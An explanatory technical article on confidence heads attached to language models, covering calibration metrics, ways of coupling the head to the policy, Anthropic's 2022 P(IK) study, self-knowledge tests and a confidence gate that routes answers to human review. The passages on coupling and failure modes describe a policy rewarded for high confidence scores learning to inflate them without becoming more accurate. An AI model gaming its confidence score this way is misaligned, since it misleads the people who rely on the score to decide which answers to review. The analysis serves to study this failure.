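# Confidence heads that share a network with the policy they judge

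## What a confidence head is and how it can share a network with the policy

A confidence head is a small output layer on a neural network that estimates the probability that the network's answer is correct. It takes as input the internal numbers the network computed while producing that answer. Researchers have added confidence heads to language models, image classifiers and protein-structure predictors, mostly so that people or other software can decide which outputs to act on. Developers usually keep training the network to do its task better, which changes the internal numbers the head depends on. Researchers therefore have to establish how accurate the scores are initially and whether they stay accurate as the network changes.

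### Trunk, head and policy

A large language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers called the trunk. Each layer computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. An output layer, or head, turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and the model writes an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The trunk and this token head together make up the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the part of a system that picks its actions, which here are the tokens of the answer. A confidence head is a second output layer on the same trunk that turns a hidden state into a single number between 0 and 1.

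The head can be tiny. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, add the products and an offset, and map the sum to the range from 0 to 1. Their model has about two billion parameters and a hidden state of 2,304 numbers, so the head has 2,305 parameters. They use the hidden state at the last token of the answer because each position in such a model can use only the text up to that point, and only the last position can use the whole question and answer. Researchers call such a head a probe when training it leaves the model unchanged.

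Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong an output was. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. By default, the gradient of the head's loss runs back through the head and into the shared trunk, so training the head also changes the policy, though designers can choose to prevent this.

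In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check against a known solution sets the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a mistake. So this training doesn't directly encourage the model to track how likely it is to be right.

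### Why attach one

A firm that uses a language model to process loan applications can let the model act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or have a person check every answer and lose most of the time saved. With a confidence score for each answer, the system can instead act on answers that score at or above a threshold and send the rest to a human reviewer. The model does not produce a suitable score on its own. It computes a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and, as Alves and Vermeersch note, none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

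Sharing the trunk means the score takes little extra computation, because the policy has already computed the hidden states that the head uses. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) timed a small four-layer network that takes the hidden states of an eight-billion-parameter model as input. It added 0.199 milliseconds per response, roughly 1/1,900 of the 0.372 seconds needed to generate the response. A common alternative, sampling ten answers and measuring how well they agree, took 3.2 seconds per question in the same comparison. Fitting the head requires access to the hidden states, so a customer who can reach a closed model only through its text interface cannot use one.

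### Scoring a question and scoring an answer

A confidence score can estimate whether a model will answer a question correctly or whether a particular answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls the first P(IK), for the probability that "I know", and the second P(True). P(IK) applies to a question before the model has answered it, and its true value is the share of sampled answers that would be correct. If the model gets a question right in seven tries out of ten, the true P(IK) is 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues trained a head for P(IK), but got P(True) by showing the model its own answer and taking the probability it assigned to the word "True".

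A question score is available before the model spends compute on an answer, so a hard question can, for instance, be passed to a stronger model instead. But every attempt at a question gets the same score, so the score can't be used to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. This matters a lot for a review gate, because the reviewer needs to know which answer is wrong.

The answer score is also usually the more accurate of the two. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of five open-weight models before and after they answered factual, logical and mathematical questions. The probes fitted after the answer had lower calibration error through most of the network. Confidence that the models stated in words also mostly improved after answering. On mathematics, where working through the problem turns up the most new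 information, the stated confidence of two closed commercial models went from barely separating right answers from wrong ones to separating them fairly well. Kale also trained a predictor on the hidden states from before the answer to imitate the probe fitted after it, and this made up much of the difference between the two without waiting for an answer.

### What makes a score good

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, among all answers with score p, the fraction correct should be p, for every p from 0 to 1. No finite test set can check this exactly, so researchers sort answers into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration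 error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

The best possible ECE is zero. The value is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Papers also choose bins differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

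Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a model gets 75% of its answers right, a head that always outputs 0.75 is perfectly calibrated but no help to a reviewer. Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing AUROC.

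The Brier score covers both. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits it into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy across the bins. Despite its name, it measures error, so smaller is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as the head sorts answers into groups whose accuracy differs. Uncertainty equals a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it changes when the policy is trained but does not depend on the head.

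Reliability is the easiest of these parts to repair. Platt scaling, an old and popular method, uses answers whose correctness is known to fit two numbers that stretch and shift the scores on a log-odds scale. Guo and colleagues found that a version with a single number was often enough for the image and text classifiers of 2017. Rescaling with a positive stretch factor keeps the answers in the same order, but it cannot separate answers to which the head gave the same score.

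Training a head needs a loss that makes the true probability the best output. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule. In the version of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and the head gives it the score q. The expected penalty is

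p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest at q = p and nowhere else. The plain absolute difference between score and outcome looks just as reasonable and fails. With p = 0.6, a score of 0.6 costs 0.48 on average and a score of 1 costs only 0.40, so training on that loss would push the head to extremes. The other common choice is the logarithmic score, also known as cross-entropy, which is strictly proper as well and punishes a confident mistake much harder.

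### Four ways to couple the head to the policy

With a **frozen trunk**, the developer finishes training the model, freezes its weights, and then trains only the head. Training the head therefore can't make the policy worse, and the hidden state for a given input stays the same. The confidence score can still be inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The trunk can train on the main task while a stop-gradient keeps the head's loss from affecting it. A stop-gradient passes the hidden state forward to the head unchanged but sends no gradient back. This differs from freezing because every weight of the trunk still trains on the main task, as *Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, a 2024 paper on image classifiers, uses a stop-gradient so that an uncertainty head can train alongside the classifier. Ni and colleagues instead store hidden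 states during task training and fit a separate network to them afterwards, which also leaves the policy unaffected.

If the head's gradient is left open, its loss also trains the trunk, as when Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned their whole model together with the P(IK) head. The trunk can then learn to represent whatever predicts correctness, but the two losses may pull the same weights in different directions. An and colleagues tested a robot policy with a head that predicts where the gripper will next make contact. The policy completed 93.1% of simulated tasks without the head and 85.5% with the head's gradient open. With the gradient blocked, the best version reached 96.2%, but it also fed one of the head's internal features back into the policy, so the block alone does not account for the gain over the headless policy. These figures may not carry over to confidence heads, since this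 head predicts contact, but they show that adding a head can substantially reduce a policy's task performance.

The developer can also make the policy's reward depend on the confidence score, for example by rewarding answers that the head rates highly when no answer key is available. This can be done with or without a stop-gradient between the head and the trunk. A stop-gradient keeps the head's loss from changing the trunk, but it doesn't keep the policy from learning to raise the score. The policy samples answers, some of them produce hidden states that the head scores highly, and training on the reward makes those answers more probable. The effect depends largely on whether the reward favours high scores or accurate ones. The reward used by Damani and colleagues adds a Brier term to correctness, which favours confidence that matches the outcome.

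Value heads, which predict future reward to steady reinforcement learning, raise many of the same design questions.

### Three ways the score can fail

**A stale head** is one that was fitted to an earlier version of the policy or trunk and is no longer accurate for the current one. The policy may have improved on questions where the head still gives low confidence, or the trunk may now encode the same information along different directions in the hidden state. In both cases the trunk still contains the information a head needs, so refitting the head on new answers from the current policy makes it accurate again.

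A confidence head can stay accurate through a good deal of ordinary task training, at least on mathematics with one family of models. Ni and colleagues fitted their network on data up to one stage of RLVR and tested it on the policy from another, in six mismatched pairings. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119, close to the 0.896 and 0.096 they got at the end of training with all the data. The score held up less consistently on the later stages of a policy that a different method had trained to reason about its confidence in writing. They suggest that this training shifted the hidden states further. A head may therefore not stay accurate when training changes how the model works through a problem.

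**Lost information** is a fault of the trunk. If training has erased the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, no new head can recover it. A task reward scores only the answers, so training on it may not preserve a correctness signal that doesn't help produce them. Fitting a fresh head tests for this loss. If the fresh head does well, the old one was stale. If it does badly, the information may be gone, or it may survive in a form that a linear head is too simple to use, so a larger head is worth trying before concluding that the information is lost. Freezing the trunk prevents this failure, and letting the head's gradient flow into the trunk helps prevent it.

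**An inflated score** rises because the policy is rewarded for high scores, without a matching rise in accuracy. Refitting the head helps only for a while if the same reward stays in place, because the policy can learn to get high scores from the refitted head too.

### A hundred answers before and after training

For example, a policy might answer 100 questions. The confidence head scores 50 of the answers at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right. Each score equals the fraction of those answers that are right, so the expected calibration error is 0. If answers scored below 0.7 go to a person for review, that person checks the 50 answers at 0.6 and finds 20 of the 25 errors.

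Now the developer trains the policy further without updating the head. On the same questions, the policy gets 48 of the first 50 right and 40 of the second 50, but the scores are still 0.9 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.20, each on half the answers, so ECE is 0.13 and the head has become underconfident. The ranking is intact because the group with the higher score is still more accurate. The gate also still works, sending the reviewer 10 of the 12 remaining errors. However, the reviewer now finds only 10 mistakes in the 50 answers read, down from 20.

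The Brier score is misleading here because it improves from 0.165 to 0.121 while the head gets worse. Reliability, the error term, rises from 0 to about 0.022, but uncertainty falls from 0.188 to 0.106 because the policy makes fewer mistakes. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.88 would now give a Brier score of 0.106, which is better than the stale head's 0.121. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only across the same set of forecast situations, and training the policy changes the set of outcomes to forecast.

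Platt scaling can correct the head's scores exactly in this case, because the odds of a right answer rose by the same factor, 8/3, in both groups (from 9 to 24 in the first and from 1.5 to 4 in the second). The corrected scores are 0.96 and 0.80, and ECE returns to 0. At a threshold of 0.7, the gate then sends nothing to review and all 12 errors pass. That is the correct result if the threshold was meant to let the system act on any answer at least 70% likely to be right. If it was meant to send the weaker half of the answers to a person, it has to change along with the scores.

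The other two failures would produce different scores on the same improved policy. In one, the trunk no longer distinguishes the groups, and a refitted head might give every answer 0.88. In the other, a reward for high scores might push the outputs up to 0.99 and 0.95.

| Policy and head | Scores for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Errors caught at 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 20 of 25 |
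| After training, stale head | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 10 of 12 |
| After training, information lost | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 of 12 |
| After training, inflated score | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0 of 12 |

The stale head has the worst ECE of the four, but it is the only one of the three failing heads with which the gate still catches anything. The lost information shows up in AUROC, but the inflation does not. The small drop in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.69 comes from the changed mix of right and wrong answers, since the head still ranks the answers in the same order.

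## Anthropic's P(IK) head of 2022

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic added a confidence head to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. They worked almost entirely with pretrained models and warned that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback, would be less well calibrated. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still train heads to predict P(IK) and still disagree about whether such heads measure the model's knowledge or only the question's difficulty.

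Anthropic's researchers first considered having the model write out its confidence as text, in steps of ten percentage points, hoping that a few worked examples in the prompt would then help on new kinds of questions. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they used a head, which can also give a score at any point in a text.

### How they trained the head

The training labels came from the model's own answers. The model answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, meaning that it sampled each token from its unmodified probabilities. For trivia, the prompt began with ten other questions and their answers, which got the model to answer in the right format. The format mattered because grading was a simple string comparison. Each answer produced one training example, which paired the question with the label "I know" if the answer was right or "I don't know" if it was wrong. The example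 did not include the answer.

A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared 30 times in the training set, 20 times with one label and 10 times with the opposite label. The loss was cross-entropy, a strictly proper score, so the average loss over the 30 copies is lowest when the head outputs 20/30.

The labels are noisy. If a model gets a question right half the time, the share of right answers among 30 samples has a standard error of about 0.09. Kadavath and colleagues found that an unusually large batch helped with the noise, and used 7,680 examples per training step, equivalent to 30 samples for each of 256 questions.

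The head gave an output at every token, but the loss applied only at the last token of the input. The researchers fine-tuned every weight of the model along with the head, at a third of the pretraining learning rate.

This target is a success rate, which isn't always the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A composite integer has divisors other than 1 and itself, and 74 of the first 100 integers are composite. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its true P(IK) is about 0.75 even if it hasn't learned what "composite" means. A head that outputs 0.75 here is well calibrated, but anyone who takes the score as a measure of knowledge will be misled.

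### A changed copy of the model that answered

Fine-tuning the whole model makes it less clear in what sense the head and the policy share a trunk. The original model produced the answers, and the labels record how often they were correct. Fine-tuning then changed the weights, so the network that outputs P(IK) is an altered copy of the one whose success it predicts. The two have the same architecture but compute different hidden states for the same question.

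If a developer keeps answering with the original model, the labels are correct, but scoring is no longer a small addition to the compute, because every question also has to go through a second 52-billion-parameter network. If the altered copy also gives the answers, only one network is needed, but the labels describe an earlier policy, so the head may be out of date from the start. The loss also covers only the P(IK) output, so nothing in it keeps the copy's answers as good as the original's.

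Full fine-tuning also limits what a good score can show about the original model, because the fine-tuned network may have learned to compute something that the original never computed. A probe on a frozen trunk, by contrast, can use only what is already in the hidden states.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, explicitly used two models, a base model that wrote the answers and an adapted version that judged them. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the judges were trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. They would prefer a single model for both jobs, but warn that the correctness labels would then change during training. They also added a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions. Averaged over six base models,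 the penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so drifting from the base model mainly hurt calibration in this case.

The more training changes a model's answers, the faster the labels go out of date. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained three open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as how likely they were to get a problem right. They took most of the labels once, from the model before training, but tested each trained model against its own current behaviour, so the same weights produced both the behaviour and the predictions. Refreshing the labels during training made no significant difference. However, they too used low-rank adapters, and they attribute the result to how little these changed the models' behaviour. Full fine-tuning can change a model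 much more, so the 2022 labels probably fitted the fine-tuned copy less well.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) scores were very well calibrated on held-out questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and better calibrated than the smallest models' scores. New kinds of questions were a harder test. Kadavath and colleagues compared a head trained on trivia alone with one also trained on arithmetic, short Python functions and LAMBADA, a task in which the model fills in a missing word in a story. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

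| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only head ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were poor, and broader training cut its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 would get. The trivia-only heads mostly erred on unfamiliar tasks by scoring too low. Broader training improved the ranking on GSM8K but turned underconfidence into overconfidence, so a developer can't assume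 that scores on a new task will be too low and raise them.

Kadavath and colleagues computed these Brier scores against yes-or-no labels, counting a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. A head that correctly outputs 0.6 for a question with a 60% success rate therefore still incurs a penalty of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. On GSM8K, questions that the model got wrong and the head scored low dominate the average, so a low Brier score there means little.

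*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the score with the success rate itself, estimated from 100 samples per question. Linear probes on three frozen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters had mean squared errors between 0.103 and 0.116 on TriviaQA. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the confidence it stated in words had an even lower error after recalibration, 0.081. So a linear probe can predict P(IK) reasonably well without fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes the model's stated confidence can do so without a head.

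### Documents and hints

Anthropic trained the head on bare questions, but supporting material in the prompt also affected its score. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average score. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

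The researchers also added hints to GSM8K problems. Showing more of a correct worked solution generally raised the score, and did so more consistently for the head trained on four tasks. Bad hints, which were the model's own solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the head. Hints written for a different problem lowered the score.

If the head had only memorised which topics the model tends to get wrong, adding the article would not have changed its score, because the topic of the rodeo question stays the same. But the change doesn't show that the head measures anything specific to this model. An article that contains the answer makes the question easier for almost any reader, so an estimate of general difficulty would also change.

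### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

Kadavath and colleagues needed models with different knowledge to separate the two explanations. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining text. One was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then fine-tuned each model to predict P(IK) from its own TriviaQA results.

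The two models got many of the same questions right and wrong, so the informative cases are the test questions that only one of them answered correctly. A alone got 650 right, and B alone got 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each head gave higher average scores to the questions its own model got right, which wouldn't have happened if both had estimated the same general difficulty, so the scores contained some information about the particular model. The differences were small, at 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B, and both heads averaged below 0.5 even on the questions that only their own model got right.

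A head could achieve these results without using information private to the model. Suppose A's pretraining text contained little about sport. A's labels would then include many failures on sports questions, and any network trained on those labels could learn to give such questions low scores. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore fine-tuned both models on A's labels and, separately, both on B's. If a model's hidden states contain private information about what it knows, each model should predict its own results better than the other model can.

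| Starting model | AUROC on A's results | AUROC on B's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted its own results better than A did, by 0.026, but A had no advantage over B in predicting A's results. Part of B's lead may come from B being a better starting point for any prediction of this kind. If predicting oneself adds a fixed bonus s and starting from B adds a fixed advantage t, the table gives s − t = 0.0002 and s + t = 0.0257, so s and t are both about 0.013. The self-prediction bonus is therefore very small, and it rests on a single pair of models. Kadavath and colleagues call the findings "mixed but encouraging", which seems fair for 2022.

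### The same test on later models

Most later versions of the swap have had less encouraging results. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Classifiers using general-purpose text embeddings, with no access to the answering model's hidden states, also did about as well as probes on the frozen model.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with much larger models. Llama3-70B was fine-tuned to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Its predictions were 77.6% accurate, while Qwen2.5-72B's predictions of Llama3-70B's correctness were 78.2% accurate. These similar scores are only weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting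 success would be about as accurate.

In another, more informative experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on the past results of eight models, this time with the answers included, and compared it with eight copies that were each trained on one model's results. The joint version's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average, so much of what predicts correctness seems to be common to many models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this overlap can hide a private signal. Their three main models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, got the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe on one model's hidden states can therefore pick up signs of that model's success and still predict another model's success correctly most of the time. On full test sets, they found no reliable advantage in using a model's own hidden states over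 another model's.

They then tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much as Anthropic had done with its 12-billion-parameter models. A model's own hidden states now gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but gave no advantage on maths problems. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that comes from recalling facts. It was also small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three smaller models when a 32-billion-parameter model was added as a competitor, and was not always statistically significant.

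Testing only on disagreements also favours a model's own probe, because a probe that relies partly on signs of another model's success will tend to fail where the two models differ. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information about factual questions, but a developer would gain little from that information on an ordinary mix of questions.

Tests in which models describe themselves in words give similar results. Zeng and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself could, although another pair of models showed a self-prediction advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on input embeddings matched the model's own performance in the self-report tests it covers. Input embeddings are the vectors that a network looks up for each token before its first layer runs, so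 they can't contain the result of an attempt to recall a fact.

The hidden state may contain more information once the model has answered. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied trivia answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, using the hidden state at the line break just after each answer. For wrong answers that the model changed on a second attempt, they tested how well they could predict which changes would be right. A probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities together did no better than chance. The hidden state thus contained information about the model's ability to correct itself that its outputs did not reveal. This does not establish private access, which would require a comparison with what other models can predict.

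For maths, the difficulty that probes detect is at least different from difficulty for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes on the hidden states before the answer predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, probes trained on gpt-oss-20b's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states work just as well for maths, so these probes may be detecting what is hard for language models in general.

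Later probes trained on trivia have also transferred unevenly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probes' AUROC on GSM8K was only about 0.6 to 0.7, close to the 0.624 of Anthropic's trivia-only head.

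Predicting success from the question alone gets harder when a model reasons at length before answering. As Lugoloobi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information remained in a form that a linear probe could not use. However, the nonlinear network did worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate on competition problems.

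## A linear head on a frozen model that decides which answers people review

Anthropic trained a head to predict success from the question alone, and the training changed the whole network. Alves and Vermeersch, of the consulting company Egen AI, kept the network frozen and scored finished answers instead. They trained only a linear head with 2,305 parameters on top of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. They wanted to know how many answers a system could act on without human review while keeping those answers at a chosen accuracy.

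### Labels from an automatic grader

The questions came from two public datasets. SQuAD pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer. TruthfulQA, used in multiple-choice form, has common misconceptions as its wrong options. The model gave one answer to each of 88,086 training questions and 10,705 validation questions. A program counted a SQuAD answer as correct if it contained a reference answer and was not much longer, or if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer's. By these rules, 75% of the training answers and 81% of the validation answers were correct.

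The model gave a short answer to every question, followed by a sentence of explanation. The head's input was the final-layer hidden state at the last token, after the explanation. Running the model over all the questions took six GPU-hours, and fitting the head took under two minutes. A developer who later changes the model can therefore refit the head with little compute, as long as there are reference answers to grade the new answers against.

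Alves and Vermeersch compared the head with several other scores. The token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the short answer's tokens. The text-only predictors are three classifiers trained only on the text of the passage, question and answer. Laya is a small open model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions, which Alves and Vermeersch used without further training. They also had Gemma judge its answers in a separate call and, in another run, write a self-score next to each answer. The last three columns of the table give coverage, the share of answers the system can act on while keeping those answers at least 90%, 95% or 97% accurate.

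| Score | AUROC | ECE | Resolution | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
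| Gemma's self-score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The head's lead is modest at the 90% target and very large at 95%. AUROC measures the whole ranking, whereas performance at a strict target depends on how many wrong answers score near the top.

In a batch of 1,000 answers, a little over 190 would be wrong. At the 95% target, the head would let the system act on 621 answers, about 30 of them wrong. Reviewers would read the other 379 and find about 160 mistakes. With the random forest, they would have to read 773 answers to find about 185 mistakes.

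The 95% is an average, and answers just above the threshold are less reliable. Moving from the 95% target to the 90% target automates another 23.4% of the workload, but judging from the table, only about 77% of those extra answers are right. A firm that cares about each decision should check the accuracy near the threshold as well as the average.

Alves and Vermeersch chose these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, which could have inflated the results. When they chose the threshold on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, the head's coverage at 95% was almost the same, at 61.9%. The text-only linear classifier did worse, reaching only 94.2% accuracy on the held-out answers with a threshold chosen for 97%.

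### Why the worse-calibrated score makes the better gate

The head's ECE was about three times that of Gemma's self-score, yet the head automated most of the work and the self-score automated none. This is possible because the gate depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. The developer takes answers whose correctness is known, sorts them by score, and picks the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers are accurate enough. For the head, the threshold for 95% accuracy was 0.53. Read as a probability, that score would mean a 53% chance of being right, but 95% of the answers that scored at least 0.53 were right.

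The self-score had a low ECE because almost all of the more than ten thousand answers got the same score, which was close to the model's overall accuracy. No threshold could separate the answers that shared that score. The self-score took only eight distinct values, and even the answers with the highest self-scores were less than 90% accurate as a group. Gemma's scores as a judge took only 13 values and were nearly as useless for the gate.

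Laya failed for a different reason. Its scores covered a continuous range and matched the observed accuracy well, with a reliability error of 0.005 against the head's 0.07. But it had less than half the head's resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, so too many wrong answers still scored near the top.

The head's miscalibration was also easy to correct. Before correction, its Brier score was 0.16, no better than giving every answer a score of 0.81. Platt scaling cut its ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the lowest of all the methods. The same correction left the self-score's Brier score at 0.15.

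The gap between the head and the self-score may have to do with how models produce stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a linear probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence, so a hidden state can change a lot along one and very little along the other. However, Gemma 2 2B is a weak judge, and larger models can do better. Yang and colleagues found that, on trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b's recalibrated stated confidence was more accurate than a linear probe.

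### How class weights lower the score

Part of the head's miscalibration came from its loss function. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one in training, so Alves and Vermeersch gave them less weight:

loss = −w × y × log q − (1 − y) × log(1 − q)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the head's score, and w is the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data, 0.25/0.75 or about 1/3. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is

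−wp × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 1, the head gets its lowest loss when its score q equals the true probability p, as it should under a proper scoring rule. With any other weight, the best q differs from p. Its odds, q/(1 − q), are w times the true odds, p/(1 − p), so with a weight of 1/3 the head's odds of a right answer are a third of the true odds.

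A true probability of 0.75 then becomes a score of 0.5. A true 0.5 becomes 0.25, 0.81 becomes 0.59, and 0.95 becomes 0.86. A score of 0.5 means the answer is as likely to be right as the average training answer, so 0.5 is a reasonable cutoff for sorting answers into better and worse than average. At that cutoff, the head accepted 76% of the right answers and rejected 82% of the wrong ones. But a user who takes the score as a probability will think the model is much less accurate than it is.

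Because the distortion is known, a developer can undo it without new data:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

By this formula, the gate's threshold of 0.53 corresponds to a probability of about 0.77. The correction adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds of every score. Platt scaling can learn the same shift from graded answers, and leaving out the weights would avoid the problem.

Alves and Vermeersch name the class weights and a difference in grading as causes of the head's low scores. Each SQuAD training question had a single reference answer, while validation questions had 1.7 on average. A good answer with different wording could count as wrong in training but right in validation, and the head learned the stricter training standard. When the validation answers were graded against a single reference, only 74% were correct, and the head's reliability error fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

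The formula suggests that the weights were not the only cause. With w = 1/3, the gap between p and q is largest at p = 0.63, where it is 0.27, or 0.07 when squared. For the weights alone to produce a reliability error of 0.07, almost every answer would need a true probability near 0.63, and the head's scores were far more spread out than that. The inverse formula therefore corrects only part of the error, while Platt scaling on the validation answers corrects for both causes.

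### New questions for the same head

Because the trunk never changes, training cannot make this head out of date. But the questions can change, and the main results provide little evidence of how well the head works on questions unlike those in SQuAD, which supplied 98.5% of the validation answers.

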